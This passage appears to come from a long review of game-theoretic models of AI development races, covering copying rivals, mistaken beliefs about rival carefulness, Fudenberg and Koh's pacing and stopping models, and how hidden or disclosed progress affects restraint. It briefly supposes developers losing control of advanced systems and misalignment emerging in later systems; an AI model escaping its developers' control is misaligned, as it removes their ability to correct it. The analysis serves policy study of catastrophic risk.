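It might end that way if the first safe system can protect against later dangerous ones, which is also one of the main reasons for wanting a careful developer to win. But the winner would need enough power and time to stop or contain its rivals before one of them caused a disaster. Its own later systems would also have to be safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that serious misalignment, where a system does not act as its developers intend, could appear only in a system more powerful than the first AGI.

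### When rivals copy the leader

A leader that slows down loses less of its lead if the rival depends on its work. Suppose every unit of the leader's progress gives the rival 0.6 units through copying. If the leader makes 10 fewer units of progress, the rival makes 6 fewer, and the gap narrows by only 4.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the winner may not be able to keep AI capabilities to itself because, unlike conquered territory, they can spread through theft or independent discovery. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation, and that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They place the companies at levels 2 to 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would reliably keep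 out a state's highest-priority operations.

This weakens the case for racing, because the rival benefits from part of the leader's extra effort. But slowing down still has drawbacks. A rival that copies well stays close behind, so the leader never has much of a lead to use for safety work. The rival may also copy the capabilities without the precautions and remain as dangerous as before. Better security would help with both problems, since it protects the lead without speeding up the leader's own development.

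### Two players who each think the other careless

The third premise, that the rival is less careful, is hard to check, even though it is easy to believe. Suppose two players are evenly matched and each has a 20% risk of causing a disaster if it wins. Either could reduce its risk to 10%, but doing so alone would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 25%. The total risk of disaster would then fall from 20% to 17.5%.

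Now suppose each player mistakenly thinks the other's risk is 40%. Each calculates that its own buffer would raise the total risk from 30% to 32.5%, so neither keeps one, and the actual risk stays at 20%. If both had kept a buffer, their chances of winning would have stayed equal and the risk would have been 10%. Each would make the same mistake if it put the other's risk at anything above 30%.

Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely because a player sees its own precautions but not its rival's. The development of the atomic bomb shows how a belief about a rival can outlast the rival. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Physicists later found flaws in his calculations but still worried about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. The United States had pressed on partly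 because it feared that Nazi Germany was building a bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the test.

Rivals may still not be equally careful, since companies and governments differ in what they test and how they respond to warning signs. A player may have good evidence that its rival takes more risks. But the argument requires evidence of how much more, and distrust of the rival doesn't provide it.

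### The case for staying ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the view they oppose into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; a country's security depends on who gains that advantage; and some other country is already racing to build AGI or probably will. This view has official support in the United States, where in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI.

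They give three further arguments for speed. Safe AGI could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases, and it is better to have them sooner. AI safety research may depend on advanced systems, both to study and to do some of the research. If AI systems begin to speed up AI development, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

The second of these is the best argument for a careful developer staying ahead, because it suggests saving the buffer for later. Suppose the careful player in the first example can slow down only once, and doing so cuts its chance of winning from 60% to 30% whenever it happens. Its rival has a 25% risk. If the player slows down early, it has only weak systems to study, so it reduces its own risk only from 20% to 18%, and the total risk rises from 22% to 22.9%. If it waits until better systems are available, the same slowdown cuts its own risk to 10%, and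 the total falls to 20.5%.

This plan requires the player to slow down when the time comes. If it keeps postponing the slowdown to protect its lead, the total risk stays at 22% at best. The plan also assumes that the lead will last, but copying or a burst of progress by the rival could erase it.

People who want to stay ahead often care about more than the risk of disaster. Against the 25% rival, the buffer lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points, but it also raises the chance that the rival wins safely from 30% to 52.5%. A state that considers a safe victory by its rival more than one fifteenth as bad as a disaster would therefore reject the buffer, even though it makes everyone safer. Many disagreements about racing may come from how people weigh these two outcomes.

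Another argument for speed applies no matter who is ahead. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states are more likely to misjudge each other. Faster development would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading to corner-cutting. Kreps's argument is persuasive if the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives, but states could remain just as unsure about what a rival's AGI can do.

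### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the racer itself more dangerous. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Many safety methods detect when a system has become too dangerous, which achieves little if the developer is unwilling to stop. Addressing other dangers requires laws or international agreements, which faster AI development does little to speed up.

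Racing can raise the total risk even when it makes the careful player more likely to win. For example, say the rival would pose a 40% risk if it won. If racing raises the careful player's chance of winning from 60% to 80%, but also raises the risk it would pose by winning from 20% to 30%, the total risk goes up from 28% to 32%. Advocates of staying ahead could reply that advanced systems will do enough safety research to offset the lost time. Nobody knows whether they will, because it depends on how hard the remaining safety problems are.

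Winning the race may also bring less than supporters of racing assume. A decisive strategic advantage might require being many generations ahead, and a rival that can copy or sabotage the leader's work may never fall that far behind. If AI progress suddenly accelerated, the leading government might pull away, but it would also have less time to keep its systems under control, and it would have no advantage if it lost control of them.

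The paper's final argument is that a rival's behavior depends on one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoners' dilemma in which racing is always the better choice. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing, because of the added dangers, and the payoff for racing alone, because the prize is doubtful. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint now both give 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but it still never does worse than restraint and does better when the rival races. Restraint becomes the better answer to restraint only when they finally raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. The case against racing therefore depends on the players being able to obtain those benefits.

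With the final payoffs, a player should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so this figure is just an illustration. They take no position on what to do if a rival will race no matter what, because they consider that situation unrealistic.

Their evidence that no full race had begun by 2025 includes limited government investment in frontier AI, the movement of researchers between countries, and the free release of many advanced models. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its visible spending showed a race to AGI. A year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still conclude that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.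 Visible spending cannot rule out a secret program, and a government could change course quickly. But the evidence counts against treating a Chinese race as certain, and American efforts to win could help cause one.

Even a modest response from the rival can change the result. In the example with the 40% rival, the buffer raised the total risk from 28% to 31%. If the careful player's restraint eased the pressure on the rival, and the rival then reduced its own risk to below about 36%, the total would fall instead. The rival could do this without stopping or matching the buffer.

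Rendall and colleagues add a danger that the total-risk formula leaves out. A country that expects to lose the race might start a war to stop its rival from winning, especially if the rival's AI appeared to be improving itself rapidly. They think the nuclear weapons on both sides make a deliberate attack hard to imagine while AI still looks harmless. But they also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. If so, a player that really is more careful than its rival can still increase the danger by staying ahead.

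## Pausing a race and letting the rival catch up

In most of the race models so far, each player chooses once and cannot change course after seeing how its rival reacts. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms see each other's progress and can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. A leader that slows down still loses its lead, but a rival that catches up may then have its own reasons to stop.

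### A safety level that keeps rising

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a pause doesn't reduce it. The safety level, which could stand for alignment research or how well institutions are prepared, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm exactly at the safety level can stay there by developing at speed g, which is called pacing.

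Only the more capable firm creates danger, and only when its capability exceeds the safety level. Above that level, the hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives, never falls as capability increases, and each further step adds no more to it than the step before. Unlike the users of Diekert's reservoir, the firms know where the danger begins, but they don't know when disaster will strike if they go past that point. This is a state risk, so it continues during a pause above the safety level.

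Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

Each firm's profits rise at the proportional rate α with its own capability and fall at the proportional rate β with its rival's. Development costs nothing, and because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate, r, of 3. The example has no specified unit of time, but the numbers are easier to picture if one unit is ten years. Profits then grow at 10% a year when both firms race and 5% a year when both pace, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

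### Three levels of danger

Racing firms pull further ahead of safety over time, so the hazard they face may keep changing. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazards. It is an average of the hazards along the way, with more weight on the periods that contribute more to the firms' expected profits.

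Let h be the effective hazard, and suppose the two firms start level with each other and with safety. If both race forever, each can expect

1/(r − α + β + h)

times its current rate of profit. If both pace forever, each can expect

1/(r − g(α − β)),

which is 0.4 in the example, or four years of profits at today's rate. Racing together is worth more than pacing together if h is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. This cutoff is simply the extra profit growth that the firms get from racing together.

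A firm that paces alone gives up more than that, because its own growth slows while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. The growth it gives up is (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 in the example. A leader facing a rival that always races will therefore race too unless the effective hazard is above 1.0.

The table compares payoffs at three levels of effective hazard. The "paces alone" column assumes a leader at the safety level whose lead is so large that the racing rival never catches up.

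| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Either firm can secure the racing payoff by racing, because a slower rival would only increase its profits and would not change the danger. At and between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but racing in every situation is not, because a leader at the safety level would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival kept racing.

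The two cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart. If a rival's progress did not harm a firm, the cutoffs would coincide, and firms that preferred joint pacing would never be stuck in a race. More direct competition for the same customers therefore widens the range in which firms can be stuck racing when they would prefer joint pacing.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that tries to pull ahead gains no lasting lead, because its rival matches its speed at once. This works only if the rival notices immediately, and the same paper finds that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

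### What a leader gains or loses by waiting

Suppose the leader is at the safety level, with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9. If the leader races, the chance of disaster is about 33% within five years and 80% within ten. The ten-year risk is higher than a constant hazard of 0.9 would imply, because the firms' heavy discounting gives little weight to the later, more dangerous years.

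If the leader paces instead, its rival catches up after two years, and neither firm faces any danger in the meantime. The leader's payoff then depends on what happens next:

| The leader's plan | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Race at once, while the rival races | 0.3448 |
| Pace until the rival catches up, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Pace until the rival catches up, then both pace | 0.3699 |

If the rival will always race, slowing down gives the leader two safe years but loses its advantage, so the leader does slightly better by racing at once. If the rival will pace itself after catching up, slowing down is clearly better.

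The leader may not know which kind of rival it faces. With these payoffs, waiting is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will pace after drawing level. The required chance falls to 7% with half the lead and rises to 48% with twice the lead. If the lead is more than about 0.29, racing at once is better than waiting even if the rival is certain to pace afterward.

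A larger lead therefore makes this leader less willing to slow down, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' race it allows the leader to be safer. The results differ because this race has no finish line, and the reward for waiting, a period of joint pacing, begins only after the rival catches up, which takes longer when the gap is larger. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is high enough that a leader at the safety level paces no matter how large its lead is.

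The rival also does best to catch up as fast as it can. Its progress adds no danger while it is behind, and if it caught up more slowly, the leader would have less reason to wait. In this equilibrium, the two firms reach joint restraint through the rival's catching up, which the previous section treated as the main drawback of unilateral caution.

### Why a leader may not stop if safety is far behind

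If the firms are already above the safety level, they must pause until safety catches up before they can start pacing. During the pause, their profits stop growing while the danger continues. The further behind safety is, the longer they must wait and the less likely they are to survive to reach the safe period.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate if the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above safety. Two level firms then prefer to pause only if safety is less than about 0.06 behind, which means a wait of up to 15 months. If safety is further behind, both firms race forever, even though this makes disaster certain eventually. They already face the full hazard, and going further does not increase it.

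If the hazard rises with distance, as in the previous example, going further is more dangerous and the firms are willing to wait much longer. When safety is 0.5 behind and needs ten years to catch up, the firms would have only a one-in-five chance of surviving the wait. The paper's formulas still give pausing a slightly higher payoff than racing, about 0.181 compared with 0.175.

A leader with a rival behind it follows a similar rule. It races to a chosen distance above safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both wait for safety and then pace together. If safety catches up first, the leader paces while the rival closes the gap. Depending on the starting position, the leader may stop immediately, race a little further before stopping, or never stop.

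Racing a little further before pausing can benefit the leader if the hazard is low near the safety level and rises gradually. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which safety advances at a rate of 0.9 and the leader, already above safety, makes a short run before it pauses. With a constant hazard, such a run never helps, so the leader pauses either immediately or not at all.

A pacing equilibrium does not guarantee that the firms will pace from every starting point. Two firms that would have slowed down while capability was close to safety may refuse once capability is far ahead, even though their interests and beliefs have not changed. If the model is right, delay can make voluntary restraint impossible.

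### Faster safety and more patience

Faster progress in safety has two opposing effects on the incentive to race. Racing firms pull ahead of safety more slowly, so racing is less dangerous. But pacing firms can also advance faster, so racing adds less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety progress never increases the overall incentive to race. The table shows this for the example in which the hazard rises with distance.

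| Speed of safety | Effective hazard | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing |

However, even very fast safety progress may not end a race. As the speed of safety progress approaches the maximum speed of capability, the danger of racing and the extra growth it brings both shrink toward zero in proportion. Which is larger then depends on how steeply the hazard rises with distance. In the example, each unit of distance adds about 6.4 to the hazard. If it added only 3, racing and pacing would both be equilibria at every safety speed from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. Racing stops being an equilibrium at high safety speeds only if each unit adds more than 4. If each adds less than 2, lasting pacing is impossible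 at any speed.

More patient firms have more reason to pace themselves because a race is most dangerous in its later stages. If the firms in the example discount the future at 20% a year instead of 30%, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12. That is above the upper cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though the technology is as dangerous as before. This effect disappears if the hazard is the same at every distance above safety, because the average hazard is then the same however much weight the firms give to later years.

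### Agreements that depend on past conduct

The strategies so far depend only on where the firms and safety currently are. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to each other's past conduct. For example, both firms could pace until either departs from pacing, then race forever.

The threat to race is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best response to a racing rival in every situation. Under that condition, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point along the path. In the basic model, this gives the same lower cutoff as before, so threats of punishment don't allow firms to pace at any lower level of danger. With these threats, a single departure from pacing also starts a permanent race, whereas in the earlier equilibrium the rival catches up after a short dash and the firms can return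 to pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, below the lower cutoff, firms starting level with safety race forever in every equilibrium if they discount the future heavily enough. The sum of the discount rate and the effective hazard must exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example. That condition fails with a discount rate of 3. Permanent pacing is still impossible below the cutoff, but the proof does not rule out other arrangements that avoid constant racing.

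Firms may find an arrangement that they prefer to pacing. Suppose the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, and the sum of the hazard and the discount rate is less than α. The two firms can then take turns, with one racing while the other waits. A firm's profits during its own turn grow faster than discounting and danger reduce their value, so it is willing to wait for the next turn. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but the first turn takes capability above safety and exposes everyone else to a risk that pacing would have avoided. Because this arrangement requires quite patient firms, for instance with a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.7, more patience can help firms cooperate in a way that harms the public.

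Danger can limit how much risk any equilibrium involves. If r is above α and safety advances faster than 0.5, a firm that pauses is guaranteed a minimum payoff. The rival is then in front, and because a disaster would end its profits too, it has a reason to avoid the danger, which also protects the firm that paused. The prospect of this protection also makes an earlier pause more attractive, which raises the minimum further. No equilibrium can be so risky that the firms get less than this minimum. Fudenberg and Koh use this to cap the chance of disaster by any given date for firms that start level with safety. If the minimum is higher than the payoff from racing, no equilibrium has the firms racing forever from that position.

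### Why danger deters here but not in Tan's race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favors restraint, whereas Tan finds that making ruin more harmful only widens the range in which players race to their own expected loss. The results differ partly because Tan raises the harm from ruin but keeps its probability fixed, while Fudenberg and Koh raise the hazard itself. A higher probability of ruin also discourages deployment in Tan's model, because it makes the prize less certain. If deploying AGI costs 10 and the chance that it is safe falls from 80% to 40%, the minimum value at which players deploy rises from 12.5 to 25.

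That is only part of the explanation, because larger losses from ruin would also favor restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They count only the firms' lost profits, and say pacing would be easier to support if firms also took account of losses to society. As with the moratorium model, the more important difference is whether a player can reduce the danger by slowing down.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a firm sometimes can't reduce the danger by holding back. If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, that firm alone determines the frontier, so the other would only lose profits by holding back. Its best response is therefore to race, however great the hazard or the harm from a disaster, as in Tan's race.

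The result changes if a firm is ahead, and so controls the frontier until its rival catches up, or if the rival might stop once the two are level. Neither can help in Tan's race, because the first deployment settles the outcome. Tan's model fits a single breakthrough that gives the winner lasting control, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits a continuing competition in which firms profit from a series of increasingly capable systems. Today's AI industry looks more like the continuing competition, but a sudden breakthrough could make Tan's model more relevant.

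The models also differ on whether a smaller disaster could slow the race. Tan predicts that "warning shots" will not, because the winner will still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an incident could make pacing possible if it convinced both firms that the hazard was higher than they had thought. But unless the incident took them past the upper cutoff, each firm would still have to believe that the other would slow down. Industry leaders' public calls for pacing might help create that belief, if the firms believe them.

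### Limits of the model

The main results are for two firms with the same profit function. The result about punishing a departure with a permanent race also holds for firms that differ, as long as each prefers joint pacing to joint racing. One firm with unusually large gains from racing could therefore block an agreement that would benefit the other.

With more than two firms, a leader would have to wait for several rivals and expect all of them to stop. Gan's model of three labs suggests this could be a serious problem. When one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a rule that binds everyone. This evidence is indirect, because Gan's labs each choose a fixed share of computing power for research and cannot reward or punish one another as the race goes on.

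Safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model also advances by itself, at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. Real firms decide how much to spend on safety, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms spend less when the industry is more divided. A pause would be worth more than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies if it freed researchers to work on safety, but it might slow safety research if that research needs access to increasingly capable systems.

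At the rate Gan assumes for illustration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But Gan also describes a case in which slower development adds to the danger even though safety knowledge keeps growing. If systems in use are equally dangerous at every level of capability and advancing adds no danger of its own, slowing down only prolongs the dangerous period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid the danger entirely by staying at the safety level, but this may not be possible with real AI systems.

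Both firms in the model also have the same top speed, so a lead never grows while both are racing. If more capable AI sped up the leader's own research, a pause would set the leader back more than it does in the model, and a racing leader could leave its rival permanently behind. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments may care less about a steady flow of profits than about who is ahead.

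Finally, both firms are equally careful. The same safety level protects both, so the rival can catch up without creating danger. Suppose instead that the rival's precautions are weaker, so its safety level is always 0.05 below the leader's. In the earlier example, it would start at 0.10 with a safety level of 0.15 and take two years to catch up with the pacing leader. It would pass its own safety level after one year, so the second year of the leader's wait would no longer be safe.

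## What each player can see of the other's progress

A leader that slows down to let its rival catch up has to find out whether the rival then stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how far two firms advance when this news is immediate, late or hard to trust. The firms start level and move at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. Once both have stopped, the danger ends, but they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

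A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage gain in profit from further progress with the chance of losing all its profits. If another month of progress would raise profits by 4% from then on but carries a 3% chance of losing all of them, the month is worth the risk. The firm stops when the chance of loss is as large as the percentage gain.

### How far two watchful firms go

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the final frontier lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, which Fudenberg and Koh call a monopolist's stopping point. The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it always believed that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm expects its next step to win customers from a rival that has stopped. The rival takes the same step, so the firm wins no customers, but it expects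 to win them with the following step.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for market share. A firm's own progress increases the market's value to it at a rate of 0.3 per unit, and a lead of one unit gives it 73% of the customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. When the firms are level, a small step by one raises its profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from taking the other's customers. If both take the step, each firm's profit rises at a rate of only 0.3. The table gives the resulting stopping points and the chance of reaching them without a disaster.

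| | Final frontier | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.01 | 78% |
| Lower bound | 1.91 | 56% |
| Upper bound | 3.47 | 22% |

Even the lower bound is riskier than what the firms would choose together, because a firm can still take customers from a rival that never moves.

The firms in the model don't hold the mistaken belief, but they may go as far as a firm that did, because stopping earlier would let the rival continue alone for a while and take customers. That risk ends at the upper bound, where a firm left alone in the race would also want to stop. Each firm knows that the other will see it stop and follow, so neither goes further. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

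The lower bound holds because a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from going further. The firm that stops last therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The firms can't stop together at an earlier point, because each would gain by outlasting the other.

In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different points below it. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm is designated to stop first, and in the market example both firms then stop at the upper bound. Perfect visibility prevents an endless race in that example but leaves only a 22% chance of escape. In another example, where better technology lowers production costs, the bounds are close together, at 0.51 and 0.59, and the chance of escape is about 77% at one and 75% at the other.

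The upper bound depends heavily on the danger ending when the firms stop. If the technology stays as dangerous as it was at its peak (a state risk), stopping protects a firm only from further increases in the hazard. The firm then compares its gain with the slope of the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. In the market example, this ratio never reaches 0.4, while the gain for level firms stays at 0.8, so the upper bound disappears. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere prolongs the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect. Danger has the opposite effect in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where safety eventually catches up with a firm that waits.

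It also matters that stopping is irreversible. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, threats to resume could keep a race going past the upper bound or support a stop well before it.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, it can't tell whether the rival has stopped or is still advancing. So while a firm that stops first waits for its rival to notice, its profits fall as the rival pulls ahead, and the rival's progress still exposes it to disaster.

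The paper's main example is a very dangerous race. If one unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and the firms discount the future at 10%. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. With immediate news, both firms would stop at once, and each would get a payoff worth ten years of its current profits. If both race forever, each can expect a payoff worth only 1.18 years of those profits.

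If news of a stop takes a year on average, stopping first is worth 4.68 years of profits, far more than racing. At an average delay of 15 years the two are worth the same, and at 20 years stopping first is worth only 1.07 years of profits. When the average delay is longer than 15 years, endless racing is self-enforcing because neither firm can gain by stopping alone, even though disaster is certain in the end. An equilibrium in which both stop at once still exists, but the firms may not reach it.

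A critical delay of 15 years seems too long to matter when the average time to disaster is one year. In this example it equals

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where λ is the hazard, α and β are the profit effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress, and r is the discount rate. A lower hazard or less patient firms make it shorter. If the hazard were barely above 0.5 and the firms discounted the future at 50% a year, it would be about one year. Slow news is therefore most harmful when firms are impatient and the danger only just outweighs the gain from advancing.

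With faster news, the race in this example ends in every equilibrium, though not necessarily at once. Each firm would like the other to stop first. If news takes five weeks on average, stopping first is worth 8.9 years of profits to a firm, while continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped is worth about 9.5. But each firm loses about 7.5 years of profits for every year that both continue, so a firm that waits much more than a month loses more than it can gain by stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under some conditions on profits and hazards, that the expected overshoot past the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

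### When a firm doubts that its rival will stop

So far, each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Two rational firms can both stop at a moment that each expects the other to choose, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Stopping at the same moment requires less trust when news is slow, but it creates a new temptation to keep racing past that moment and stop only after confirming that the rival has stopped.

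With the values above and an average delay of two years, stopping together is worth 10 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it never stops. Waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45 and 1.18 in the same two cases, so stopping together is better if the probability that the rival is rational is at least 8.7%. Stopping first is worth 3.24 against a rational rival, so it beats endless racing only if that probability is above 17.4%.

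| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They never stop |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may stop at once or never stop |
| Above 17.4% | They usually stop, and more reliably as trust rises |

At low trust, the rival is too likely to keep racing after a firm stops, so disaster is certain in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At high trust, a rational firm would gain by stopping first if its rival were likely enough to hold out, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever. That probability is at most about 4% if each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational.

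Cooperation looks easy at these percentages because the technology is so dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, a firm would need to think its rival was about 38% likely to be rational before stopping first was worthwhile. The middle zone would also disappear. Firms therefore need less trust when the danger is greater, as long as stopping ends the danger.

Trust also can't remove the danger from a rival that will never stop. If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one is not, in which case disaster is certain even if the other firm stops. Better trust can prevent only a race between two firms that would both have stopped if they had been sure of each other.

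Faster news does not always help when trust is low. If each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational, stopping together is possible when the average delay in news is more than about 2.3 years. Between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is an endless race, because the wait for confirmation is short enough to tempt both firms but stopping first is still too risky. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an informal understanding that a large improvement would support.

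### Progress hidden until deployment

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide both their progress and their decision to stop. Each firm keeps its newest capability internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the capability, and it produces no profits or danger. Both firms begin by pacing, with their deployed systems exactly at the safety level.

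A firm that starts racing in secret advances at speed 1 while its rival continues at the speed of safety, g. When the rival finds out, the firm is ahead by

L(1 − g).

If pacing means moving at half speed and the rival takes a year to see that the firm is racing, the firm gains a lead worth six months of full-speed progress. The rival can respond by racing too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap. The firm that raced first keeps earning higher profits until a disaster occurs.

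At low hazard, the players cannot sustain joint pacing, however short the lag. At high hazard, they can sustain it with any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the rival never retaliates. At intermediate hazard, joint pacing depends on the threat of retaliation and can last only if the lag is no longer than a critical value. The table applies the paper's formula to the profit figures from the earlier pacing example, with the same hazard at every distance above safety.

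| Yearly hazard above the safety level | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | No limit |

In this example, a lag of a few months would prevent pacing only if the hazard were just above the 5% minimum for pacing. But faster progress would make secrecy more harmful. If profits, hazards and discounting all moved ten times as fast, each critical lag would be a tenth as long, and the first one in the table would be about two weeks. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so shortening the lag makes pacing possible but does not ensure it.

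Early disclosure helps in this model because a rival that can see a firm's internal progress can respond as soon as the firm speeds up. The firm then gets no head start, so it has little to gain by trying to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal what they have not yet deployed, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models. One firm's openness is not enough, because it removes that firm's own temptation to race but doesn't let the firm see whether its rival is racing in secret.

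The assumption that internal systems pose no danger before deployment may be wrong. Fudenberg and Koh document the gap between internal and public capabilities by citing a May 2026 METR report about the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. If hidden systems are dangerous, secret racing becomes less attractive, since the firm runs the risk before it earns the extra profit. Secret racing would also expose everyone to a danger that outsiders could not see.

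### Knowing how close the rival is

Disclosure can have a different effect if it tells players how capable their rivals are before they decide how much safety to give up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams were safest when nobody knew any capability. Two states trade performance for safety as the teams did, but the better performer no longer wins every time. If one state's performance is ahead by d, it wins with probability

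1/(1 + exp(−md)).

In the table, m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. The table shows the risk of disaster when each state knows both its own capability and its rival's. The values are calculated from the model's conditions for each state's best choice, with an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Risk if capabilities are equal | Risk if they differ by 0.5 | Risk if they differ by 1 |
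|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | None | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 73% | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% | 53% | 9% |

When a small lead can decide the race, two states that discover they are level have strong reasons to cut safety, because a small cut could win it. If they discover that they are far apart, the leader can be careful and still usually win. When small leads matter little, cutting safety gains almost nothing, and even level states take full precautions.

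Public knowledge can therefore be safer or more dangerous than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Under private knowledge, much of the danger comes from weak states that skimp on safety without knowing how far behind they are. As decisiveness falls and small leads matter less, states that know they are close to their rivals become more careful faster than states that don't know where they stand.

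However, high decisiveness alone does not make public knowledge worse. Even Armstrong and colleagues' fully decisive race could be safer with public knowledge when enmity was low. Public knowledge does more harm when enmity is high and capability varies enough that the leader would be fairly safe without it.

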